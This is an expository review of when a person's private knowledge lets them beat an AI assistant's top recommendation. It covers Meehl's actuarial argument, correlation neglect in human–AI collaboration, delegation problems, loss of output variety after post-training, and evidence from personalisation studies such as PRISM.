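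Recht argues that this result nearly follows from how the comparison is set up. Meehl gave the expert and the formula the same data and judged both by their average score. Among cases with identical data x, the event happens in some share q(x). A prediction based only on x must be the same for all of these cases, so the best one depends only on q(x). If the score is squared error, the best prediction is q(x). If the future resembles the past, a formula based on careful counts of past cases will come close to the best prediction, so intuition can improve on it only slightly.

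A private fact gives the expert data that the formula lacks. It splits Fridays that looked identical into ordinary ones, with a rate of about 90 per cent, and ones with a broken leg, with a rate near zero. The 136 comparisons therefore provide little evidence about choosers who know something the system doesn't, but they do suggest that a chooser without such a fact should be slow to override the system.

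When a clinician insisted that a case was different, Meehl's answer was to check how often the clinician had been right when claiming this before. For a choice among options, that record also has to include how much was gained or lost each time. Suppose the organiser has heard that a guest hurt an ankle but doesn't know how badly. Switching to the bistro gains 56 if the guest can't climb the stairs and loses 10.7 if the guest can. Switching is therefore better on average when the probability that the guest can't climb them is above 16 per cent, so an organiser who switches on evidence that proves right only one time in five will still gain on average.

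Few people have a record of how their past overrides turned out. Someone who buys one leaving present a year will never have enough overrides to calculate a hit rate, so they have to rely on understanding why the private fact matters. Recht also notes that Meehl confined the argument to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Picking from three restaurants fits the short-list description better than thinking of a restaurant from scratch.

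### When people don't know which facts matter

In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) start with a version of the broken leg example and reach a discouraging conclusion. They compare two ways of evaluating a person, for instance in a medical diagnosis or a job application. An algorithm sees a large set of facts, the same ones for everyone. A human evaluator can take in fewer facts but learns them through conversation, so they can be the ones that matter for the person being evaluated.

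In the model, n yes-or-no facts about a person determine an outcome, such as how serious an illness is. Some facts are standard, such as test results, and the evaluator always sees them. The value of context is the most the person could gain if the evaluator also saw a well-chosen set of the other facts, limited to a fixed fraction of all n. Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as n grows.

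The proof assumes that the person has no idea how any of the nonstandard facts bears on the outcome, and that having more facts in the world doesn't make the outcome easier to predict overall. As n grows, there are more selections to reveal, which raises the chance that one of them is very favourable. But each selection also leaves more facts unknown, and the evaluator has to average over every combination of those. The effect of this averaging outweighs the higher chance of a very favourable selection.

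Suppose there are 20 nonstandard facts and the evaluator can learn up to two. There are 211 possible selections, and each leaves at least 18 facts unknown, so at least 262,144 combinations remain possible. If the outcome for each combination is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the average of 262,144 outcomes has a standard deviation 1/512 that of a single outcome. Even the most favourable of the 211 selections would, on average, raise the evaluation by less than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of outcomes.

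More data eventually becomes more useful than better-chosen data for someone who wants an accurate evaluation. Iakovlev and Liang calculate that if the human sees 10 per cent of the facts and the algorithm sees 90 per cent, 14 facts are enough to make the algorithm the better choice, under mild conditions on the person's preferences. Someone who would rather avoid a variable evaluation, such as a risk-averse worker whose wage depends on it, has the opposite preference.

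The theorem doesn't apply to the crutches. Iakovlev and Liang set aside the possibility that the human has information the algorithm can't access, which is what makes a fact private. The organiser also knows how crutches affect climbing stairs, and the paper shows that such knowledge changes the result. For example, a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. In a simple version of that case, where outcomes range from −1 to 1, revealing the one fact with a known effect moves the evaluation from 0 to 0.5, no matter how many other facts there are. Context also keeps its value if only a few facts matter and the person can disclose them all, as when a job candidate's ability depends on ten things that can be covered in one interview.

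The theorem is more relevant to someone who feels that their case is unusual but can't say why. Such a patient might tell a doctor about their diet, work and sleep in the hope that something proves important. Iakovlev and Liang's result suggests that facts selected this way will seldom change the evaluation much. The assumption of complete ignorance fits dinners and presents poorly, because people usually know at least whether a fact counts for or against an option. In those choices too, a private fact helps only if the person sees how it bears on the options.

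### Counting the same evidence twice

Choosers who understand their private fact can still combine it badly with the ranking. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has some information and receives a recommendation from an AI. For common measures of error, including squared error, they prove that

gain from the AI's help = marginal value of its information − cost of misusing it.

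The marginal value of the AI's information is what a perfect reasoner would gain by adding it to the person's own. Extra information never hurts a perfect reasoner, who never misuses it. The same algebra applies when a person joins an AI that would otherwise decide alone. The net gain is the marginal value of what the person knows, minus the loss from combining it badly with what the AI knows.

Two pieces of information can be far more useful together than separately. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people, using different evidence. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1 per cent. A menu of AI proposals can combine knowledge in a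 similar way. Only the organiser knows about the crutches and only the assistant knows which restaurants have stairs, and neither fact helps to choose a restaurant for this group without the other.

Misuse in the model takes the form of correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues measure the shared part with an overlap coefficient λ, the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They describe the accuracy of each source by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its error. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everybody knows at the start, τH for the person's information and τA for the AI's, and T for the sum of all three. The expected squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

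1/T + 2λτA/T²,

compared with 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone.

With no overlap, the extra term disappears and the person improves on the AI however precise it is. With overlap, the person improves on the AI only if the AI's precision is below a certain limit. When τ₀ and τH are both 1, that limit is about 2.6 times the person's precision if a quarter of the AI's evidence is shared, and 1.4 times if half is shared. If three quarters or more is shared, the combination never beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

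The proposer doesn't have the private fact, so its scores can't already reflect it, but the chooser may also count other information that they do include. An organiser who has read the same reviews as the assistant may mark the bistro down for slow service, although its score of 76 already reflects those complaints. The same double-counting can happen once the organiser tells the assistant the private fact. Suppose that after hearing about the crutches, the assistant suggests a restaurant with one shallow step and scores it 78, including a deduction for the step. If the organiser deducts another 5 points for the step and picks the bistro, the group loses 2 points.

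In the model, λ stays roughly constant as AI systems improve if they keep using the same kinds of sources, but it can change when they gain access to new ones. For example, an assistant that starts reading the group's messages may already have accounted for an injury that the organiser thinks is private. To avoid counting the injury twice, the organiser needs to know what the ranking includes.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI will eventually do better alone. This follows from positive overlap and a fixed human error. Training people, or giving them an interface that separates new information from what they already know, would delay this.

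### When the chooser has other interests

So far the chooser has wanted what is best for everyone at the table, but people who choose for others may use what they know for their own ends. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or hand the decision to a better-informed agent. One of Xu's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a social worker may know things about a family that the county's risk score leaves out, but might also investigate too rarely because investigations are a lot of work.

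The model has two states of the world and two actions. The principal and the agent each have a threshold, the probability at which they would switch from one action to the other, and they disagree when the probability falls between the two thresholds. Xu proves that handing over the decision helps the principal only if one possible finding by the agent would put the probability below both thresholds and the other would put it above both. Whichever finding the agent makes, a principal who saw the same information would then make the same decision.

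In the dinner example, the other guests are the principal and the organiser is the agent. The group's past bookings suggest a 5 per cent chance that somebody can't manage stairs. As calculated above, the guests would want to switch to the bistro if that chance reached 16 per cent. The organiser lives next door to the bistro, which makes it worth 5 extra points to the organiser, who would therefore switch at 8.5 per cent.

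An organiser who knows nothing more accepts the upstairs restaurant, as the guests would. If the organiser hears a vague rumour, it puts the chance that a guest can't climb stairs at either 0 or 10 per cent, each equally likely. At 10 per cent the organiser picks the bistro, which is worth 76 to the guests, although the upstairs restaurant is still worth 80. The guests therefore lose an average of 2 per dinner. If the organiser knows for certain who can climb stairs, they always choose correctly, and the guests gain an average of 2.8. So a little private knowledge is worse for the guests than none, and complete knowledge is best. Xu proves that this can happen whenever the principal and the agent initially agree on the action that the agent likes less than the principal does.

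If the guests can decide case by case whether to leave the choice to the organiser, better information never harms them. A rule that a person must always decide removes that protection. Xu shows that when the thresholds differ and the agent's knowledge is imperfect, there are always some cases in which the algorithm alone would do better. Xu applies this result to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. That application reads the article strictly, since people can oversee a system without making every decision.

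The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's preferences and how reliable the agent's information is, which guests at a dinner rarely do. When people choose for themselves, the two thresholds should match and the problem disappears, unless they have biases such as excessive caution or a preference for doing nothing. Xu counts these biases as misalignment too, and they can lead people away from what would serve them best.

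### Conditions for a better pick

A private fact makes a person's pick better than the top pick when:

1. The fact changes the order of the options. It has to move the top pick below an alternative, and lowering every option equally doesn't do that.
2. The menu contains the better alternative. Otherwise only a new request can help.
3. The chooser sees what the fact means for each option. This takes knowledge of the options as well as the circumstances, such as which restaurants have stairs.
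4. The chooser weighs the fact against the ranking, discounts it if it is uncertain, and doesn't count again what the ranking already includes.

Someone choosing for other people also has to want roughly what they want.

The gain can shrink quickly when several conditions are only partly met. In the restaurant example, knowing about the crutches is worth 5.6 per dinner when every condition is met. If the menu includes a step-free restaurant only half the time, and the organiser thinks of the stairs four times out of five, the average gain falls to 2.24, assuming the two are independent. Mistaken overrides reduce it further. Nine groups in ten could manage the stairs, and each of these groups loses 10.7 if the organiser passes over the upstairs restaurant. If the organiser makes that mistake with 23 per cent of them, the gain disappears.

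## Whether the proposals differ where the private fact matters

A private fact can't help someone choose among options that it affects equally, as with the three upstairs restaurants. The more its effect differs between options, the more the chooser can gain from knowing it.

Suppose an assistant ranks four options equally, and private knowledge moves the value of each one up or down by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the four amounts are independent, a fully informed chooser gains an average of 10.3 points over someone who takes the top pick. If every pair of amounts has correlation ρ, the average gain is

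10.3 × √(1 − ρ).

When the amounts are positively correlated, part of each is common to all four options and, like the group's tiredness, doesn't change their order. The gain is 7.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.3 at 0.9. Two independent options would give a gain of 5.6, which is more than four options give at 0.9. An assistant would have to offer about a thousand options that correlate at 0.9 to match four independent ones.

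### Different wording and different options

Researchers usually measure variety by comparing texts, which isn't the same as measuring this correlation. Suppose a tenant asks for three letters about a broken boiler and knows that the landlord ignores any request without a deadline. Three differently worded letters are no use if none sets a deadline. Two letters that differ only in one sentence about a deadline give the tenant a real choice, although a program that compares texts would rate them as nearly identical.

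In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that a model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, and drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. They compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the untuned model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished assistants. On story-writing prompts, the distance for one assistant fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

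A set of proposals can therefore look more varied than it is. Differences in meaning are a better measure of variety than differences in wording, but they still include some that don't matter to the chooser, such as the cuisines of three restaurants that are all upstairs.

### Why training narrows the answers

The loss of variety in a model's answers is known as mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues derive how strongly approval training can cause it when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Training with a penalty of strength τ then gives A a probability proportional to

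π₀(A) × p^(1/τ),

where π₀(A) is its probability before this stage. B's probability has the same form, with 1 − p in place of p. If the starting model produces both equally often and 80 per cent of raters prefer A, the odds in A's favour become 4^(1/τ). Developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the odds are about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even a 55–45 split becomes 88–12.

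If most raters prefer a conciliatory letter to a firm one, a model trained on their ratings will probably write three conciliatory letters for a tenant who asks it for a letter three times.

Researchers blame different parts of the training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the single best answer, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also blames maximisation. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, because one number has to control both how varied the answers are and how close the model stays to its starting point. These accounts are compatible, because maximisation pushes the model towards one answer and the penalty at its usual strength is too weak to prevent that.

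*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer with some probability, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is sound, but an answer with a one-in-a-million probability will almost never be among four proposals shown to a person.

The same formula applies to whole strategies as well as single answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on how often a trained model uses the strategy with the highest reward. If the starting model used that strategy 10 per cent of the time, its reward is at least 1 higher than every other strategy's, and τ is 0.1, the limit is above 99.9 per cent.

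Variety can shrink even among equally good answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. An ideal model would spread its answers over all the valid ones, but a real network may not be able to do this without also giving invalid ones. If the penalty is weak, training then favours a narrower model that makes fewer mistakes.

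Approval training may not be the main cause of lost variety in current assistants, because the earlier fine-tuning on example answers can remove more of it. Karouzos and colleagues found that one Olmo assistant, fine-tuned on the outputs of just two other models, lost 62 per cent of its variety in meaning during that stage and only another 4 per cent during approval training. A second assistant, fine-tuned on more varied examples, lost 38 per cent and then 23 per cent. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent on average. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, also found that, of all the training steps, fine-tuning on examples did the most to make a model's answers resemble those of other models.

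### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. A person who consults a second assistant may therefore get few new options.

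The study also collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers. Reward models agreed with people less when the answers were similar in quality, and tended to give different scores to answers that people rated about equally. The top pick in a ranking from such a model can therefore score higher than the other answers without being better, and a person who trusts that score may ignore a useful private fact.

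In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the similarity figures. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, with a similarity of only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

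The re-examination also looked at the study's main illustration, a plot in which metaphors for time seem to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In original responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90 per cent used a river and 3 per cent used weaving. The rest were spread over many rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have long compared time to a river too, so without a matched set of human answers, nobody can say whether the models' answers vary less than people's here. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says its reference pairs aren't a matched baseline.

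Parikh's census avoids embeddings by asking for single words. It gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 per cent of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

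A longer list of proposals may not help much if the later ones are just as predictable. When the census asked models for a condiment, those that didn't answer "ketchup" said "mustard" 91 per cent of the time. But a request to name a condiment or a tree is a request for a typical example, and nothing depends on the answer. Advice is a better test, because the kind of reply that would help can depend on the person's circumstances.

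### Advice that always reassures

Suppose someone asks how to win back a friend who has stopped replying, but leaves out that they broke a promise to that friend. They may need a reply that challenges them to apologise, and they won't find one among six differently worded reassurances.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared replies from people on Reddit with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro across 1,280 situations. They classified replies by whether they offered comfort, challenge or practical help, and by whether any comfort or challenge was constructive. A language model judged that 46 per cent of the human replies offered constructive comfort, compared with 91 to 99.8 per cent of the AI replies. With other judges the gap differed in size, but the AI replies still offered constructive comfort more often.

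The researchers then came close to testing a menu by drawing six replies per situation from a small Olmo assistant. They used the human reply to judge which approach each situation called for. When it called for comfort, at least one of the six replies matched 97 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for practical help and 7.9 per cent for a constructive challenge. So a person who privately knew that they needed challenging would usually have found nothing suitable among the six. Popular Reddit replies aren't always good advice, so these figures measure how varied the assistant's replies were more than how good they were.

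A narrow default matters less if the chooser can ask for something different. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether that remains possible. The study used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, and repeatedly tested them on new questions.

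The copies trained on example answers soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions. At first they could still take the other side when instructed to, but this ability declined with further training, and eventually many gave the trained answer whichever side the instructions described. The same happened when the researchers trained on preferences instead of examples, and a weaker penalty made it worse.

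Mostly, the models had lost the ability to recognise which answer matched the instructions. By the end, the Llama copies could almost never do this. After brief training on recognition alone, both recognition and obedience to the instruction rose above 90 per cent, while their default answers changed little. The two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. When models answered in their own words, the ability to switch sides lasted longer but eventually declined too.

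Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas commercial assistants learn from many signals at once. The experiment still shows that offering a narrow range of proposals and being unable to widen it on request are separate problems, and that the same training can cause both.

### Where models vary as much as people, or more

Some tuned models give more varied answers than people do. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices.

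The researchers tested four small models already tuned to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the programs' structure, two models were less varied than human programmers and two were more varied. The lowest ratio was 0.74. So tuning doesn't always leave a model less varied than people, and a model can be too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

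Losing variety can also improve a menu. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated variety among correct answers from variety caused by mistakes. On one set of programming problems, only 38 per cent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of the lost variety came from mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent remained, so the model had mostly lost acceptable alternatives. In story writing, judges preferred both finished assistants to the untuned model more than 97 per cent of the time, although the assistants' stories were more alike.

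Other work cited in these papers supports this. Skobelev and colleagues report that Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that approval training made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to how varied responses to instructions were. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found more variety among the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models.

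The useful measure for a chooser is the number of good options that suit different circumstances. Counting all outputs overstates this number when many are wrong, and the average similarity between outputs can be high even when a few differ in valuable ways.

### Asking for a wider menu

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics with 15 models. One told the model to act as a poet known for startling images. This raised one measure of how widely the embeddings spread from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Some rewordings did reduce the most common idea's share of the answers that the researchers could classify, from 48 to about 35 per cent. Asking for originality therefore seems to change how models express ideas more than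 the ideas themselves.

Asking for several options in one reply may work better than asking the same question several times. When models were simply asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of 750 replies offered a list instead of a single metaphor. Of the 37 images across all the replies, 26 appeared only in the lists. Five of the 15 models produced most of these lists, so the comparison partly reflects differences between models.

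A chooser can also name the circumstances that the options should suit. The organiser might ask for one restaurant without stairs, one on a tight budget and one for a group that has to leave early. The request doesn't reveal which circumstance applies, so the organiser can still protect a guest's privacy. Options designed for opposite circumstances are especially useful. In the calculation above, choosing between two independent options gains 5.6 points, but choosing between two with a correlation of −1 gains 8.0.

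A menu of proposals that differ where the private fact matters can be worthwhile even if some of them have lower average scores. Suppose three alternatives each score 10 points below the top pick, and private knowledge affects the value of all four options independently. A chooser who weighs both the ranking and the private knowledge gains a little over 4 points on average. That is more than the 3.3 points gained from four equally ranked options when the effects of private knowledge correlate at 0.9.

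Whether an assistant would produce such a menu is less certain. In the closest test, Kumar and colleagues told the Olmo assistant how comforting or challenging its advice should be, and how far it should support the person's own judgement. This roughly tripled the chance that a set of six replies would include a constructive challenge when one was needed, but only to 22 per cent. The person choosing also has to think of the right circumstances before seeing the menu, which is difficult if they remember the fact only when they see the options.

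### Training models to offer more variety

Developers can change the training objective itself. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the penalty in two and gives variety its own weight, α. If the starting model produces both answers equally often, an 80–20 split among raters becomes a 94–6 split in the output at α = 0.5 and stays 80–20 at α = 1. In experiments with a small model, the method gave better combinations of quality and variety than raising the temperature, the usual way to make output more random. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts, it beat standard training by 10 per cent. Standard training remained better on easier problems, and too much variety eventually lowered quality.

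*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers when it is assigned different numbered roles. The model answers each request in six roles, and each answer earns a bonus based on how far its meaning is from that of the nearest other answer. Answers below a quality threshold earn no bonus. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on general ability tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. But the bonus rewards any difference in meaning, so six restaurants with different cuisines could earn it even if all six were upstairs.

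Training an AI to copy varied human answers can make its proposals worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained the Olmo assistant on Reddit replies, its range of approaches became as wide as people's. But where the human reply challenged the person constructively, 57 to 68 per cent of the model's replies were harsh and unhelpful. Experienced advice-givers ranked the models that imitated people above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time.

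A better training method kept the approach of the human replies but let the model write the words, then trained the model further on quality ratings. This version challenged people in 51 per cent of the cases where a judge model rated a challenge as needed, and in 6 per cent of the cases where it did not. In a second study, raters expected the new version to help more than the original in the long run 56 per cent of the time. They had no clear preference about which reply the person would want immediately, and they rated the new version as slightly more harmful.

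Some methods train models to produce a particular distribution of answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their models on real survey responses, and with more than about 3,000 examples every model's typical ratio came within 10 per cent of 1. Training on less data sometimes made the variety less realistic. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each side of a disagreement should appear, and penalise the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the answers moved closer to the target while the model still learned to earn more reward on a separate question.

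These methods are the most direct way to make proposals differ in substance, but the developer has to decide in advance which differences matter. The developer of a restaurant assistant can easily anticipate that price and step-free access will matter, but is unlikely to anticipate that two of tonight's guests aren't speaking and need a table large enough to keep them apart.

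## What personal preference data adds to a general ranking

Developers can't foresee every difference that will matter to a person choosing among proposals, but they can record what that person has liked before. If these records predicted most of people's disagreements with the general ranking, people would seldom need to override it. Researchers have tested this mainly on chat replies.

### How often people disagree with a pooled ranking

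Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, the public dataset of people's judgements of AI replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most participants held six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, they typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest.

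The participants' task was close to choosing among AI proposals. They rated answers to their own questions, so their ratings could reflect facts about their lives that the models didn't have. The dataset also links each rating to an anonymous participant, so researchers can compare one person's ratings with everyone else's.

No single model suited most people. In the American sample, people chose the most popular model only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random. But this figure overstates how much people's tastes differ, because even the best model sometimes gives an answer that nearly everyone would rate poorly.

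A reward model trained on many people's ratings gives a better measure, because it scores each reply separately. Researchers take pairs of replies that a person rated differently and count how often the model gives the preferred reply the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, tested on people whose ratings it hadn't seen. Other models trained on pooled ratings do about as well on PRISM, so people disagree with the pooled ranking in roughly one pair in three. Some of these disagreements come from weaknesses in the model, since a version with half a billion parameters was right about three percentage points less often.

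### Tuning a model to one person

PRISM-X tested whether people prefer a model tuned to their own ratings. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on the PRISM data. One learned only from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a set of numbers for each participant. The researchers compared these with the original model and with one given a written description of the participant.

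The 530 returning participants typed a message, saw all four replies side by side without knowing which model wrote each one, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen on first reply | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
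| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled ratings produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Individual tuning added a statistically significant 1.46 points. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, and after the full conversation, neither tuned model was clearly more likely to be ranked first. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more for a weekly subscription to the individually tuned model than to the original, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

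The pooled model may already have been partly personalized. People with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn what kind of answer suits each kind of question without data on who is asking. For example, someone who asks for help understanding a Bible passage has revealed something about the answer they want. The poor result for written descriptions is weaker evidence about personal data, because those replies were the shortest and the models were small.

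### Predicting a person's next choice

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the original PRISM data to test several kinds of personal information separately. Their sample contained 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 people. They set aside one conversation at a time and predicted how the participant had ordered its replies. Their basic pooled model used features of the text, such as length and relevance, as well as which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen. It ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly. They then added information about the person, or replaced the pooled model with a better one.

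| Change to the basic pooled model | Effect on pairs ordered correctly (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
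| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct pair in about 770, compared with one in 90 for the better pooled model. Written comments were the only personal information whose gain had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above zero, and that interval wasn't adjusted for the number of things tested. No interval in this comparison went above 0.30 points, so larger gains are unlikely with these methods and this amount of history, though other methods might do better.

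Feature weights learned from a person's other ratings improved predictions of the scores but not of the order, which is what matters when an assistant ranks a menu.

In a separate test on PRISM, Cai, Li and colleagues (*One Adapts to Any*, 2026) found that none of five existing personalisation methods beat a pooled model, which scored 64.4 per cent. Their own method scored 65.3 per cent when it started from a newer reward model and 64.9 per cent with the older one, so nearly half of its gain over the pooled model came from the newer reward model.

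Results for entertainment are similar. In *Rushes* (2026), players of an interactive story picked what happened next from a short list that an AI wrote. A method based on popularity alone predicted 36.4 per cent of their choices. A model that learned from each player's past choices predicted 37.7 per cent. GPT-5 did worse than the popularity method, even when given the player's history.

### Why six conversations are too few

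People's tastes differ even though these gains are small. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people rewarded several features, especially length. On their scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in six gives length a weight below 0.06, nearly ignoring it, and another one in six gives it more than 0.40.

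It is hard to tell which kind of person is using the assistant. The median participant had six conversations, with an average of 3.7 rated replies in each, or about 22 ratings. Comparing replies within a conversation uses one rating to set that conversation's general level, which leaves about 16 independent comparisons for estimating the weights of 12 features.

When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two random halves of each person's conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. They then simulated people whose tastes differed as much as their model had estimated. The correlations were still below 0.05, and doubling the differences in taste raised them to no more than 0.13. Six conversations can therefore be far too few to detect real, lasting tastes.

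The simulated correlation for length was 0.044, with about three conversations in each half. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with more data, implies that each half would need about 65 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5. A daily user has that many in about two months. But in ordinary use people usually see one reply and don't rate it, so each conversation would give a commercial assistant less information than a PRISM conversation does.

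Short histories also make it hard to tell which users the general ranking serves badly. One version of Cai and colleagues' method predicted users' choices correctly in 65 per cent of pairs on average, but in only 38 per cent for the tenth of users it predicted worst. These users may have unusual tastes, but if each user had only ten independent test pairs, chance alone would bring the average for the worst tenth down to about 38 per cent, even if the method suited everyone equally well.

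Longer histories seem to help. Cai and colleagues also tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 training comparisons from each person it learned from. The method raised accuracy from 67.8 to 69.6 per cent, about twice the gain on PRISM.

The strongest result for personal data comes from creative writing. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers each chose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs of short passages, ranging from Renaissance poetry to stories by language models. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8 per cent of that reader's other choices, and 15 choices were enough for about 70 per cent. A model of the majority's choices reached 67.7 per cent, but it was predicting the majority's choices rather than each reader's, so the difference doesn't measure what personal data added. The readers agreed with each other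 very little, so an assistant that recommends novels may gain more from a reader's history than one that answers miscellaneous questions.

### What people say they want

An assistant could also ask people about their tastes. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues checked whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to replies that had more of it. They measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting figures and names to estimate factual content, and found almost no connection on average.

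The researchers did find a connection when they replaced those measures with other participants' opinions of each model. For example, people who cared relatively more about factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered factual. So people's stated priorities reflect what they value, but a ranking can't easily use them. A priority like factuality doesn't specify how long a reply should be, although participants tended to see longer replies as more factual.

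Specific comments were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, which may be why written comments predicted choices relatively well. But the researchers' search rules found requests for shorter replies from only 7 per cent of participants and for longer replies from 24 per cent, though the rules missed many indirect requests.

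*LiteraryTaste* also found that readers' answers to a survey about their tastes barely predicted their choices. Changes of mind are unlikely to explain this, because the survey and the choices were part of the same study, and in PRISM-X 92 per cent of participants said that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still reflected their wishes.

### Length and flattery

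Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature that Chen and colleagues measured. Among replies to the same message, each standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the message was associated with 3.7 more points and lists or headings with 1.9 more, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with 2.1 fewer.

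A preference for longer replies isn't necessarily superficial. The PRISM researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words, so a longer reply may have had room for a useful detail. The preference is also largely shared, so a pooled ranking already includes it. Length explains disagreement with the ranking only to the extent that people differ in how much they care about it.

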